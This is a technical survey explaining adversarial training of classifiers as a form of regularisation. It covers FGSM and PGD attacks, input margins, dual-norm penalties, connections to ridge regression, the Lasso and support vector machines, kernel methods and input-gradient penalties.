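# Adversarial training as regularisation: input margins, smoothness and the cost in accuracy

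## Adversarial examples, adversarial training and regularisation

Adversarial training fits a classifier, usually a neural network, so that small deliberate changes to an input do not change the predicted class. Ordinary training adjusts the network's weights to lower the average loss over a set of labelled inputs, where the loss is a number that is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability. Adversarial training first alters each input, within a fixed limit, to raise the loss as much as possible, and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered input. Researchers developed it mainly as a defence against attacks, but they noticed early that it also behaves like regularisation, meaning any change to training that favours simpler or smoother functions over the closest fit to the data.

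### One photograph, and the size of a change

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) added a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda that the image classifier GoogLeNet had labelled correctly. GoogLeNet then labelled the picture a gibbon. A person sees no difference, because no colour value moved by more than 0.007 on the network's input scale, roughly the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. The altered photograph is an adversarial example, an input altered within a set limit so that the model gets it wrong. Random noise of the same size rarely does this, because the effects of its individual changes mostly cancel. The pattern worked because it was calculated from the network's derivatives to move every value in the direction that raised the loss.

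The perturbation budget, written ε, limits the size of the change to an input. Its value is meaningful only with a specified norm, which is a way of measuring that size. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute value of any entry in the change, the ℓ2 norm is the change's Euclidean length, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. A change of (3, −4) has size 4 in ℓ∞, 5 in ℓ2 and 7 in ℓ1.

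A common choice for images is ε = 8/255 in ℓ∞. An image file stores each pixel as three numbers (red, green and blue) from 0 to 255, which software usually rescales to run from 0 to 1. The budget lets each number change by up to eight of the original steps, about 3% of the range, so a red value of 120 may end anywhere from 112 to 128. Some papers write the same budget as ε = 8. All the values in an image may change at once. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes. Each image has 3,072 values, and moving all of them by 8/255 gives a change of Euclidean length 1.74. A norm only roughly measures how noticeable a change is to people. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, defends using one on the narrower ground that it makes the attacker's power explicit and reproducible.

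### The objective and one training step

The usual formal statement comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who borrowed its form from robust optimisation:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

θ stands for the weights, x for an input, y for its correct label, δ for the change, L for the loss and 𝔼 for the average over the data. With the weights fixed, the inner maximisation finds the change within the budget that gives the highest loss. The outer minimisation finds the weights that minimise the average of this worst-case loss. If the true worst-case loss at an input is small enough, no attack within the budget can succeed there.

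Solving the inner problem exactly is impractical for a deep network, so training uses the worst altered version of the input that an attack can find. That version enters the loss whether or not it fools the model.

The cheapest attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced. It uses the input gradient, the derivative of the loss with respect to the input and not the weights:

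$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

In one training step, the program draws a small batch of images, runs them through the network, computes the input gradient and keeps only the sign of each entry. With a budget of 8/255, a red value of 120 becomes 128 if its gradient entry is positive and 112 if it is negative, however small the entry. The program clips any value outside the range 0 to 255, runs the altered images through the network with their original labels, and updates the weights to lower the resulting loss. The step takes about twice as much computation as an ordinary one.

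FGSM would find the exact worst case in ℓ∞ if the loss rose along a straight line. In a deep network the loss bends, and the best direction changes along the way. Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking several small steps and recomputing the gradient at each new position:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y))\big)$$

The symbol Π stands for projection, which moves any value outside the budget back to the nearest allowed one. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues started from a random point within the budget and took seven steps of size 2, with ε = 8. If the red value starts at 123 and its gradient entry stays positive, the value rises to 125, then 127, then 129, which projection cuts back to 128. After the seventh step, the program holds the altered image fixed and updates the weights on it, as with FGSM. Each update needs seven extra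 gradient computations, so training takes around eight times as much computation as usual.

Adversarial training holds the image fixed while updating the weights, even though new weights would have a different worst case. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions and exact maximisers, because the gradient of the worst-case loss then equals the gradient of the loss at the worst input. Neither condition holds for these networks, so the support is empirical. The adversarial loss fell steadily during training, and 100,000 random restarts of PGD on a single image ended at many different points with very similar losses. A point with a much higher loss is therefore unlikely, though still possible.

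### Old examples and fresh ones

A simpler procedure, also called adversarial training, is to attack a trained model once, add the resulting images to the training set and retrain. Echeberria-Barrio, Gil-Lerchundi and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Deep Learning defenses Against Adversarial Examples Through Visualizations*, did this with a classifier of breast-tissue images, retraining only its last layers. The new model handled 90% of the known adversarial examples, and clean accuracy fell only from 85.1% to 84.3%, but new adversarial examples were still easy to make. The team called the method a never-ending defence, which is a fair description of the version they tried.

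Thakur, Ding and Li (2020) found the same pattern in *Evaluating a Simple Retraining Strategy as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*. They added 50,000 images made with an attack called DeepFool to the CIFAR-10 training set. The retrained network classified 90% of held-out images from the old attack correctly, but a fresh run of DeepFool still fooled it 99% of the time. DeepFool has no fixed limit on how much it can change an image. It searches for the smallest change that flips the class and nearly always finds one, so the 99% figure doesn't show whether retraining moved the decision boundary slightly further from the images.

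Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, trained logistic regression to predict income from census records and scored it by balanced accuracy, the mean of the accuracies on the two classes, for which guessing gives 50%. Under attack at ε = 0.2, training on a fixed set of adversarial examples from a frozen model gave 40.38%, while training on PGD examples regenerated throughout gave 72.54%. Ordinary training, with no altered inputs, gave 64.12% even at the larger budget of 0.3, so training on the fixed set left the model less robust than ordinary training did. A likely reason is that a frozen linear model produces the same alteration for every input of a class, so the new model can learn to predict the label from the alteration.

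Regenerating adversarial examples during training became standard because the inner maximum depends on the current weights. After the weights change, an earlier worst-case example may no longer be the worst case. Goodfellow and colleagues had already updated their examples continually. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) set out the procedure for ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection. At every step, they replaced half of a 32-image batch with adversarial versions generated using the network's current state.

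However, fresh examples from a weak attack are not enough to protect a network from stronger attacks. The ImageNet network of Kurakin and colleagues, trained on a one-step attack, classified 74.5% of images correctly under that attack at ε = 8 (of 255), but only 3.0% under the iterative form of the same attack. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) traced the failure to the loss, which had become sharply curved near each image. A single gradient then pointed in an unhelpful direction, so training had weakened the one-step attack but left the model vulnerable to others. The average input gradient had also grown from 0.10 to 0.17. Adversarial training with a one-step attack can therefore make the function rougher, which is an important exception to the view of adversarial training as smoothing. Tramèr and colleagues mixed in examples from other, already trained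 networks, because the model in training cannot weaken these. The more common remedy is to train with PGD.

### Accuracy, margins and slopes

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within the budget. The PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for the same design with ordinary training. Its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. The last figure is its robust accuracy, though a better attack could lower it further. Only a mathematical proof, called a certificate, can rule out every attack within the budget.

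Accuracy counts inputs. Margins measure how safe each one is, and a classifier with two input values is enough to show how. Let the score of class A minus the score of class B be

$$s(x) = 3x_1 - 4x_2,$$

so that the model predicts A when s is positive. At the input (1, 0.5), which belongs to class A, s equals 1. This is the output margin: the score of the true class minus the highest score of any other class. The input margin is the distance from a correctly classified input to the nearest point where the predicted class changes. Here it is 1/5 = 0.2 in ℓ2 and 1/7, about 0.14, in ℓ∞. An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 0.1 can only bring s down to 0.3. With 0.15 the attacker reaches (0.85, 0.65), where s is −0.05, and the prediction flips.

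The 5 and the 7 are dual norms of the weights (3, −4). A dual norm is the most that an input perturbation of size 1 can change a linear function. When the budget is in ℓ∞, every input value can move by the full budget in its worst direction, so the effects add up and the dual norm is ℓ1, which gives 3 + 4 = 7. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual, which gives 5. Images are so exposed because these small effects add up across many input values. With 3,072 weights of average size 0.01, an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 can shift a linear score by 0.96, although each value contributes only about 0.0003.

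The Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of change in output to change in input over a region. For s it is again 5 or 7, everywhere. In a deep network it varies from place to place and is hard to compute, but it still links the two margins:

$$\text{input margin} \;\ge\; \frac{\text{output margin}}{\text{Lipschitz constant of the output margin}}$$

Zhao uses this bound as a simple certificate. For a linear classifier, the two sides of the bound are equal. Multiplying both weights by ten makes the classifier more confident but not more robust, because the output margin rises from 1 to 10 but the slope also grows tenfold, which leaves the input margin unchanged.

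### Regularisation in its ordinary form

Statisticians were trading closeness of fit for simplicity long before adversarial examples. Ridge regression fits a linear model by minimising

$$\sum_i (y_i - w\cdot x_i)^2 + \lambda\|w\|_2^2,$$

where λ sets the strength of the penalty on the weights w. The Lasso replaces the last term with λ‖w‖₁. The difference shows most clearly when the features are uncorrelated and on a common scale. Ridge then shrinks all weights by the same factor, so that weights of 2 and 0.5 might become 1 and 0.25. The Lasso takes the same amount off each and stops at zero: taking off 0.5 leaves 1.5 and 0, and the second feature drops out of the model. Both methods fit the training data less closely than plain least squares. They predict new data better when the closest fit was partly a fit to noise.

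The maximum-margin classifier, the basis of support vector machines, starts from distance instead. Suppose class A has inputs at 0 and 1 on a line, and class B has inputs at 5 and 6. Any threshold between 1 and 5 separates them. The maximum-margin rule picks 3, which leaves the nearest inputs a distance of 2 away. In more dimensions, with labels of +1 and −1, it solves

$$\min_{w,b}\ \|w\|_2^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i(w\cdot x_i+b)\ge 1 \ \text{for every } i.$$

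The constraint sets a minimum score for each input, so every input lies at least 1/‖w‖₂ from the boundary. The smallest weights therefore give the widest margin, which means that in this setting penalising the weights is equivalent to keeping the boundary away from the data.

Adversarial training also pushes decision boundaries away from the training data, which prompted the comparison with regularisation. Goodfellow and colleagues found that in logistic regression it introduces an ℓ1 term similar to the Lasso's, and they reported a small gain in clean accuracy on handwritten digits. Kurakin and colleagues instead saw clean accuracy fall by just under one percentage point on ImageNet. They suggested that adversarial training, like any regulariser, helps a model that overfits but hurts one that underfits.

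"Smoother" may describe the result of adversarial training better than "simpler". Mądry and colleagues point out that a straight line can separate a set of points and still cut through the small squares of allowed changes around them, in which case a robust boundary has to bend. Their smallest networks could not learn such a boundary, and under PGD training they ended up predicting a single class for every input. The usual claim is that fitting the worst-case neighbours of the training data enlarges input margins and smooths the learned function around the data, but lowers accuracy on clean inputs.

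## Linear models, where the effect is a penalty on the weights

For a linear model the inner maximisation has an exact solution, so adversarial training needs no attack algorithm. The solution is a formula containing the dual norm of the weights, which allows a direct comparison with ridge regression and the Lasso. The methods often give similar results. When they differ, it is usually because adversarial training applies its penalty inside the loss, whereas ridge regression and the Lasso add theirs to the loss.

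### The worst case for a linear score

Let the score be s(x) = w·x + b, with labels y of +1 or −1. The output margin is then y·s(x), which is positive when the prediction is correct. A change δ to the input adds y(w·δ) to the margin. By the definition of the dual norm, written ‖w‖\_\*, no change of size ε can lower the margin by more than ε‖w‖\_\*, and at least one change lowers it by exactly that much:

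$$\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y\big(w\cdot(x+\delta)+b\big) \;=\; y(w\cdot x+b)-\varepsilon\|w\|_*$$

A linear model with w = (3, −1) and b = 0 gives the input x = (1, 1), with label +1, a score of 2. If the attacker can change x by at most ε = 0.1 in ℓ∞ norm, the worst change is (−0.1, +0.1). The first value falls because its weight is positive, and the second rises because its weight is negative. The score drops by 0.1 × (3 + 1), to 1.6. If the limit of 0.1 applies to the ℓ2 norm instead, the attacker moves the input directly against the weight vector, by about (−0.095, +0.032), and the score drops by 0.1 × √10, to about 1.68.

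The size of the drop doesn't depend on x. An input deep inside its class loses as much margin as one next to the boundary, so the maximisation over inputs becomes a term containing only the weights and the budget. The drop can greatly increase the error rate. Goodfellow and colleagues trained logistic regression to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST, a dataset of small images of handwritten digits. Its error rate was 1.6% on the original images and 99% on images adversarially perturbed with ε = 0.25 in ℓ∞, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1.

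### A penalty inside the loss

Logistic regression uses the loss log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the output margin. Putting the worst-case margin in place of m gives the adversarial version for ℓ∞ attacks, which Goodfellow and colleagues compared with ordinary ℓ1 weight decay. Weight decay means adding a penalty on the size of the weights to the loss:

$$\text{adversarial: } \ \mathbb{E}\,\log\!\big(1+e^{\,\varepsilon\|w\|_1-y(w\cdot x+b)}\big) \qquad\quad \text{weight decay: } \ \mathbb{E}\,\log\!\big(1+e^{-y(w\cdot x+b)}\big)+\lambda\|w\|_1$$

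The same ℓ1 norm appears in both penalties, but the adversarial one sits inside the logistic loss, which weakens it at large margins because the loss flattens out there. If ‖w‖₁ rises slightly while the clean margins stay fixed, the adversarial loss of an example rises at a rate of ε/(1 + e^(m′)), where m′ is the margin left after the attack. The rate is 0.17ε for the worked example above, where m′ = 1.6, but 0.0025ε at m′ = 6 and 0.88ε for a misclassified example with m′ = −2. With weight decay, the rate is λ in all three cases. The adversarial penalty therefore fades for confident examples and stays near full strength for misclassified ones, which is why Goodfellow and colleagues expected adversarial training to make underfitting worse.

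Adversarial training, unlike weight decay, penalises the length of the weight vector only while some training inputs remain within the attacker's reach. Multiplying w and b by ten leaves the boundary where it was and multiplies every worst-case margin by ten. If all the training inputs are correctly classified and lie further than ε from the boundary, those margins are positive, and larger weights push the adversarial loss towards zero. The weights can then grow without limit, while their direction tends towards that of a large-margin classifier. Weight decay stops this growth.

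Goodfellow and colleagues also compared the two methods on full MNIST, using maxout networks, a kind of deep network whose units output the largest of several linear functions. Adversarial training with ε = 0.25 worked well. When they applied ℓ1 weight decay to the first layer, a coefficient of 0.0025 was already too large, and the network got stuck at over 5% error on its own training set. Smaller coefficients let the network train but did not regularise it. Goodfellow and colleagues attribute this to weight decay overestimating the damage an attacker can do. It penalises every weight as if one alteration could exploit them all, but a single alteration can rarely line up with the weight vectors of ten classes at once, let alone with every unit in a hidden layer.

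None of the decay coefficients tested helped, which is more useful to know than the hundredfold gap between 0.25 and 0.0025. The gap means little in itself because ε multiplies the slope of a single score in the linear formula, while the decay coefficient multiplies a sum over all the weights of a layer.

### When weight decay is itself a defence

A penalty outside the loss can also be the exact solution of a worst-case problem, but with a weaker attacker. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved this for the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m), which is zero for margins of 1 or more and rises by one for each unit below that. Their attacker has a total budget c to divide among all the training examples. If no linear classifier can separate the training data, then for any weights

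$$\max_{\sum_i\|\delta_i\|\le c}\ \sum_i \max\big(0,\,1-y_i(w\cdot(x_i+\delta_i)+b)\big) \;=\; c\,\|w\|_*+\sum_i \max\big(0,\,1-y_i(w\cdot x_i+b)\big)$$

The right-hand side is the objective of a regularised support vector machine. (The usual version squares the norm, which gives the same solutions with a different coefficient.)

The equality holds because the data are not separable, so the classifier gets at least one training example wrong. That example is already on the sloping part of the hinge, so an attacker who uses the whole budget on it raises the loss by exactly c‖w‖\_\*. Spreading the budget over several examples can't do better, because the hinge never rises by more than one unit per unit of lost margin. If the classifier gave every example a margin well above 1, the attacker would use up part of the budget just reaching the slope, and the right-hand side would only be an upper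 bound.

Adversarial training gives each example a budget of its own, which is a much stronger attacker. With 1,000 training examples, a shared budget of 0.1 can move one example by 0.1 or all of them by 0.0001. Separate budgets of 0.1 allow a total movement of 100. The corresponding hinge objective is

$$\sum_i \max\big(0,\,1-y_i(w\cdot x_i+b)+\varepsilon\|w\|_*\big),$$

where the penalty is back inside the loss and counts once for every example that is not safely beyond the margin. In the worst case its total coefficient is the number of examples times ε. Xu and colleagues considered this overly conservative when the disturbance is ordinary noise, which seldom pushes every example in its worst direction at the same time. They used this to explain an earlier observation that regularised support vector machines often beat classifiers built to withstand separate worst cases.

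Xu and colleagues also linked robustness to clean accuracy by treating the test set as a disturbed copy of the training set, so that robustness to small disturbances bounds the test error. With enough data, nearly every test input has a training input of the same class close by, and they used this to prove that support vector machines are consistent, meaning that they approach the best achievable error as the data grow. However, the proof divides the input space into small cells, and the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of input values. No feasible dataset could fill the cells for images, so the argument supports a link between robustness and generalisation but does not explain how well any real image classifier generalises.

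### Squared loss, ridge regression and the Lasso

Ridge regression and the Lasso predict numbers, using squared loss. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, worked out what adversarial training does in the same setting. Leave out the intercept and let r = y − w·x be the residual, the gap between the target and the prediction. The attacker pushes the prediction further from the target, so the worst squared error is

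$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\big(y-w\cdot(x+\delta)\big)^2=\big(|r|+\varepsilon\|w\|_*\big)^2$$

Multiplying out the square and averaging over the training set gives

$$\text{mean}(r^2)\;+\;2\varepsilon\,\text{mean}(|r|)\,\|w\|_*\;+\;\varepsilon^2\|w\|_*^2$$

For ℓ2 attacks, the last term is the ridge penalty. For ℓ∞ attacks, the middle term looks like the Lasso penalty, except that its strength depends on the average size of the residuals, which depends on the weights.

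Under some conditions that dependence disappears. Suppose all the targets are positive, the inputs average to zero, and the weights are small enough that no prediction exceeds its target. Then |r| is y − w·x, and the w·x part averages to zero, so mean(|r|) equals the mean target whatever the weights are, and the penalty has a fixed strength. The solution under ℓ∞ attacks is then also a Lasso solution for some λ, and the solution under ℓ2 attacks is a ridge solution for some λ, though no simple formula converts ε into λ. Ribeiro and colleagues showed that the match holds approximately, without the conditions on the targets and weights, when the inputs are distributed symmetrically around zero.

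They checked this on medical records of 442 diabetes patients with ten variables each, tracing how every coefficient changed as the budget grew. ℓ∞ adversarial training gave almost the same curves as the Lasso and, like it, set some weights to exactly zero. Dropping weak features in this way can reduce clean accuracy. The ℓ2 version followed ridge regression closely until the budget became large. Unlike ridge regression, adversarial training shrinks all the weights to zero once the budget ε reaches ‖Σ yᵢxᵢ‖ / Σ|yᵢ|, where the norm in the numerator is the one used to bound the attack.

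### An abrupt switch

At small budgets the two approaches also come apart, and a single data point is enough to show how. Let the target be 1 and let x have Euclidean length 1. The best weight vector lies along x, so write it as w = αx. With an ℓ2 attacker, adversarial training minimises the square of

$$|1-\alpha|+\varepsilon|\alpha|$$

Between α = 0 and α = 1 this equals 1 − (1 − ε)α, a straight line. If ε is below 1, the line slopes downwards and the minimum is at α = 1, a perfect fit. If ε is above 1, it slopes upwards and the minimum is at α = 0. If ε = 1, every α in this range does equally well. Ridge regression minimises (1 − α)² + λα², a smooth curve with its minimum at α = 1/(1 + λ).

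| ε or λ | α from adversarial training | α from ridge regression |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.53 |
| 1.1 | 0 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.33 |

The switch at 1 makes sense geometrically, because an attacker with a budget of 1 can move x to the origin, where a linear model without an intercept predicts zero whatever its weights are.

The same thing happens on larger problems. With more weights than training examples, many weight vectors usually fit the training data exactly, and the one with the smallest norm is called the minimum-norm interpolator. Ribeiro and colleagues proved that adversarial training returns the minimum-norm interpolator, measured in the dual norm, for every budget up to a positive threshold and for no budget above it. The threshold is 1/(n·max|aᵢ|), where n is the number of examples and the vector a maximises a·y subject to ‖Σ aᵢxᵢ‖ ≤ 1.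 For the single data point above, a = 1 and the threshold is 1. Ridge regression only approaches its minimum-norm interpolator as λ goes to zero. In simulations with 60 examples and 200 features, the training error of adversarial training dropped abruptly to zero at the predicted budget, while ridge regression's declined gradually.

This happens because |r| has a sharp corner at zero. Moving away from a perfect fit immediately raises the loss in proportion to the residuals, while the reduction from smaller weights is multiplied by ε. When ε is small, the reduction never outweighs the increase. In ridge regression, the squared residual is flat at zero, so even a tiny penalty shifts the solution a little.

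Adversarial training with a small budget can therefore fit all the noise in the training targets. It still favours small weights, but only among solutions that fit the targets exactly. It starts to trade closeness of fit for simplicity, as regularisation usually does, only when the budget exceeds the threshold.

### A budget that need not follow the noise

Above the threshold, adversarial training has a practical advantage over the Lasso. A good λ for the Lasso is proportional to the noise level in the targets, which is usually unknown. In adversarial training, the strength of the middle penalty term is 2ε·mean(|r|). Noisier data leave larger residuals, so the penalty grows with the noise without any change to ε.

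Ribeiro and colleagues made this precise with a bound on the prediction error under ℓ∞ attacks. The bound requires ε > 3‖Xᵀe‖∞/‖e‖₁, where e is the vector of noise in the targets and X is the matrix of inputs. Doubling the noise doubles both the numerator and the denominator, so the requirement stays the same. The matching condition for the Lasso is λ > 3‖Xᵀe‖∞/n, and its right-hand side doubles. For Gaussian noise and p features, a budget proportional to √(log p / n) is enough, and with sufficient data this lies above the interpolation threshold. On genetic data from wheat, they set ε by substituting random numbers for the unknown noise. The result was comparable to that of a Lasso whose λ they had tuned by five-fold cross-validation (repeatedly fitting on four fifths of the data and scoring on the rest).

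Zuo (2018), in *Regularization Effect of Fast Gradient Sign Method and its Generalization*, had already found this scaling for generalised linear models, which include linear and logistic regression. If the budget shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, the weights converge to their true values at the usual statistical rate. Zuo also found that when positive and negative errors are not balanced across the inputs, adversarial training adds a bias that the Lasso does not have.

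These budgets shrink as data accumulate because they are chosen to predict clean data well. A budget chosen for defence depends on what an attacker can do, so it stays fixed. With a fixed ε, the penalty does not vanish as data accumulate, so these results do not guarantee that the weights converge to their true values.

In September 2026, Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, connected shared and separate budgets in regression. Their attacker gives example i a budget tᵢ, subject to a limit on the p-norm of all the budgets together, for some p between 2 and infinity:

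$$\max_{t_i\ge 0,\ \|t\|_p\le n^{1/p}\varepsilon}\ \frac1n\sum_i\big(|r_i|+t_i\|w\|_*\big)^2$$

At p = ∞ every example gets the full ε, which is adversarial training. At p = 2 the attacker can concentrate the budget on a few examples, and the maximum equals the square of √mean(r²) + ε‖w‖\_\*. With ℓ∞ attacks this is the square-root Lasso, a variant of the Lasso that statisticians designed so that λ would not depend on the noise. Stefansson and colleagues proved that the same independence holds for every p from 2 to infinity. Every p in this range also gives exact interpolation at small budgets and the zero solution at large ones, so neither effect requires a fixed budget for each example.

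These results describe the exact minimum, but in practice models are usually trained in small steps by stochastic gradient descent. Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of $\ell_2$-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, analysed this method on squared loss with Gaussian inputs in many dimensions. Up to constant factors, the loss evolves as it would in ordinary least squares with a ridge penalty and a learning rate (the step size) that both change during training. The ratio of the weight vector's length to the typical error determines both. If that ratio converges, the final weights solve a ridge problem. But no constant learning rate guarantees steady progress towards the adversarial optimum, even on noiseless data, where a constant rate is enough for ordinary least squares.

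### From linear models to kernels

Kernel methods extend the exact formula to curved functions. They map each input to a long, possibly infinite list of features and fit a linear function of those features. The program never computes the list, only inner products between pairs of inputs, which a kernel function supplies. Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, let the attacker alter the features and not the input. Since the model is linear in the features, the worst squared error at an input is again exact:

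$$\big(|y-f(x)|+\varepsilon\|f\|\big)^2$$

Here ‖f‖ is the length of the weight vector in feature space, which for common kernels is larger for rougher functions. If a change to the input moves the features by no more than ε, it changes the output by at most ε‖f‖. This bound can be an overestimate, because not every movement in feature space corresponds to a possible input.

They fit the model by solving a series of kernel ridge regressions. After each round, they reset the ridge penalty to ε² + ε·mean(|r|)/‖f‖ and give more weight to the examples that the current function already fits closely. The penalty therefore rises with the residuals, as in the linear case. The error bound also behaves as it does in the linear case. With ε proportional to 1/√n, it grows in proportion to the noise level, whereas the bound for kernel ridge regression grows with the square of the noise level unless the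 user sets λ from the signal-to-noise ratio.

On several regression benchmarks, the method with its default budget matched or beat kernel ridge regression with a cross-validated λ. Both used cross-validation to choose the kernel width. The team also attacked the models on Abalone, a standard data set for predicting the age of shellfish from their measurements. The scores below are R², the share of the variation in the targets that the model explains. A negative score means the model did worse than always predicting the mean.

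| Training method | No attack | ℓ2 attack, 0.1 | ℓ∞ attack, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel ridge regression, λ cross-validated | 0.57 | 0.26 | −0.16 |
| Feature attack, ε proportional to 1/√n | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Feature attack, ε = 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Feature attack, ε = 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Input attack in ℓ2 | 0.57 | 0.27 | −0.14 |
| Input attack in ℓ∞ | 0.57 | 0.27 | −0.11 |

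The default budget made the model considerably more robust without measurably worsening its performance on clean data. The largest budget gave the best protection against the ℓ∞ attack but lowered the clean score by a third. Training directly on altered inputs did poorly, which is odd because that method prepares for the same attacks used in the test. The team suspects that the method's optimisation problem is harder to solve. That seems likely, since the method barely improved on kernel ridge regression. If so, the table is weak evidence that feature attacks are better in principle.

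### Is weight decay the better tool?

Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, argued that weight decay is better understood and safer. Let d(x) be the distance from x to the boundary, counted as positive where the score is positive and as negative where the score is negative, so that y·d(x) is positive for a correctly classified input. After an ℓ2 attack, the output margin of a linear classifier is

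$$\|w\|_2\,\big(y\,d(x)-\varepsilon\big)$$

Adversarial training shifts every example by ε towards the wrong side of the decision boundary. Weight decay reduces ‖w‖₂, which stretches the loss curve so that more of the correctly classified examples influence the fit. On this view, too much weight decay makes a model underfit in a predictable way, and an ε that is too large puts all the data on the wrong side and makes training unstable.

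They returned to the task of telling 3s from 7s at ε = 0.25. They initialised the weights to the difference between the average 3 and the average 7, then trained with ℓ2 weight decay. This cut the error under FGSM from 99% to 59%, while clean error rose from 1.6% to 4%. FGSM training did clearly better against FGSM, with 29% error and about the same clean error. But an attacker could reduce that model to chance accuracy by setting about 20 well-chosen pixels to their maximum value. The model with ℓ2 weight decay was reasonably robust to both attacks.

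This is a fair warning against judging robustness by one attack, but the comparison changes both the method and the norm. FGSM training penalises the ℓ1 norm, which tends to concentrate the weights on few pixels, and this helps an attacker who may change only a few pixels. Strong ℓ1 weight decay reduced the FGSM error to 25%, but Galloway and colleagues suspected that such a model would be fragile in other ways. Much of the weakness may therefore come from the choice of norm, and adversarial training with an ℓ2 budget would be a fairer comparison for ℓ2 weight decay.

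Galloway and colleagues also disputed that the adversarial penalty fades. In their runs, the loss stayed on its steep, nearly straight part for much of training, where the penalty acts like weight decay with λ = ε. This fits the formula, in which the penalty fades only for examples further than ε from the boundary. With 29% error under attack, many of these images were not that far away. Goodfellow and colleagues were right that the penalty can fade, but it may hardly do so when the budget is large. Galloway and colleagues were also right that the original MNIST comparison rested on only a single reported figure for weight decay, with few details of the set-up.

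Their case for instability is weaker. They suggested that a large ε could teach a model to prefer wrong answers, but the exact objective rules this out for logistic regression, because setting all the weights to zero gives a lower loss than any weights whose average margin is negative. Training also failed at ε = 0.5, which they attributed to the model's limited capacity. But with pixels between 0 and 1, a perturbation of that size can turn every image uniformly grey, so no classifier could succeed.

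On CIFAR-10 they compared a four-layer network with the much larger PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues. The small network did better at budgets above 40/255, and with 26% of the colour values randomly swapped it classified 63.1% of images correctly, against 31.7% for the large one. However, the small network was trained with both PGD examples and weight decay, so the result favours combining the two methods over replacing one with the other. The comparison that comes closest to isolating weight decay is with the same small network trained without it, which was usually 3 to 6 percentage points less accurate under PGD attacks with budgets below 16/255.

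Weight decay is simpler, and its penalty behaves the same way whatever the data. However, its coefficient does not specify how far an attacker may move any particular input. Under Xu and colleagues' result, the coefficient limits only the total perturbation across the training set, whereas ε in adversarial training limits the perturbation of each input separately.

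## Deep networks and the penalty on input gradients

In a linear model, the slope of the score is the weight vector, which is the same at every input. A deep network's slope varies with the input, so no norm of its weights gives the exact damage an attack can do. The size of the input gradient at each training example takes the place of that norm. For small attack budgets, adversarial training of a deep network approximately penalises this size.

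### The loss as a straight line

Close to an input x, a differentiable loss is almost a linear function of the change δ:

$$L(x+\delta)\;\approx\;L(x)+\nabla_x L(x)\cdot\delta$$

The error in this approximation shrinks with the square of the size of δ. The attacker now has the same problem as with a linear score, with the input gradient in place of the weights, so the definition of the dual norm gives

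$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta)\;\approx\;L(x)+\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L(x)\|_*$$

Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, used a first-order approximation of the loss to derive the attacker's best perturbation and the resulting gradient penalty for every ℓp norm. An ℓ∞ attacker's best perturbation is the FGSM step, and the penalty is the ℓ1 norm of the gradient. An ℓ2 attacker moves along the gradient itself, and the penalty is its ℓ2 norm. An ℓ1 attacker puts the whole perturbation on the input value whose derivative is largest in magnitude, and the penalty is that magnitude.

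The error in the first-order estimate can be calculated for logistic regression, because its worst case is known exactly. In the earlier example, the weights are (3, −1) and the output margin is 2. The ℓ1 norm of the input gradient is 4/(1 + e²), or about 0.48, so the estimated rise in loss for an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 is 0.048. The true rise is 0.057, because the loss increases faster as the margin falls.

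Training often uses an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs, as Goodfellow and colleagues did. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, worked out what this mix penalises. With δ as the worst change of size ε, the average of the two losses is

$$\tfrac12 L(x)+\tfrac12 L(x+\delta)\;\approx\;\tfrac12 L(x)+\tfrac12\big(L(x)+\varepsilon\|\nabla_x L(x)\|_*\big)\;=\;L(x)+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\|\nabla_x L(x)\|_*$$

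Training only on attacked inputs doubles the weight of the penalty to ε. For FGSM, the penalty is on the ℓ1 norm of the input gradient. For ℓ2 attacks, it is the penalty used in double backpropagation, which Drucker and LeCun proposed in 1991, reasoning that a classifier less sensitive to small input changes should generalise better. The name refers to the method's two backward passes through the network. The first computes the input gradient, and the second computes how the size of that gradient depends on the weights.

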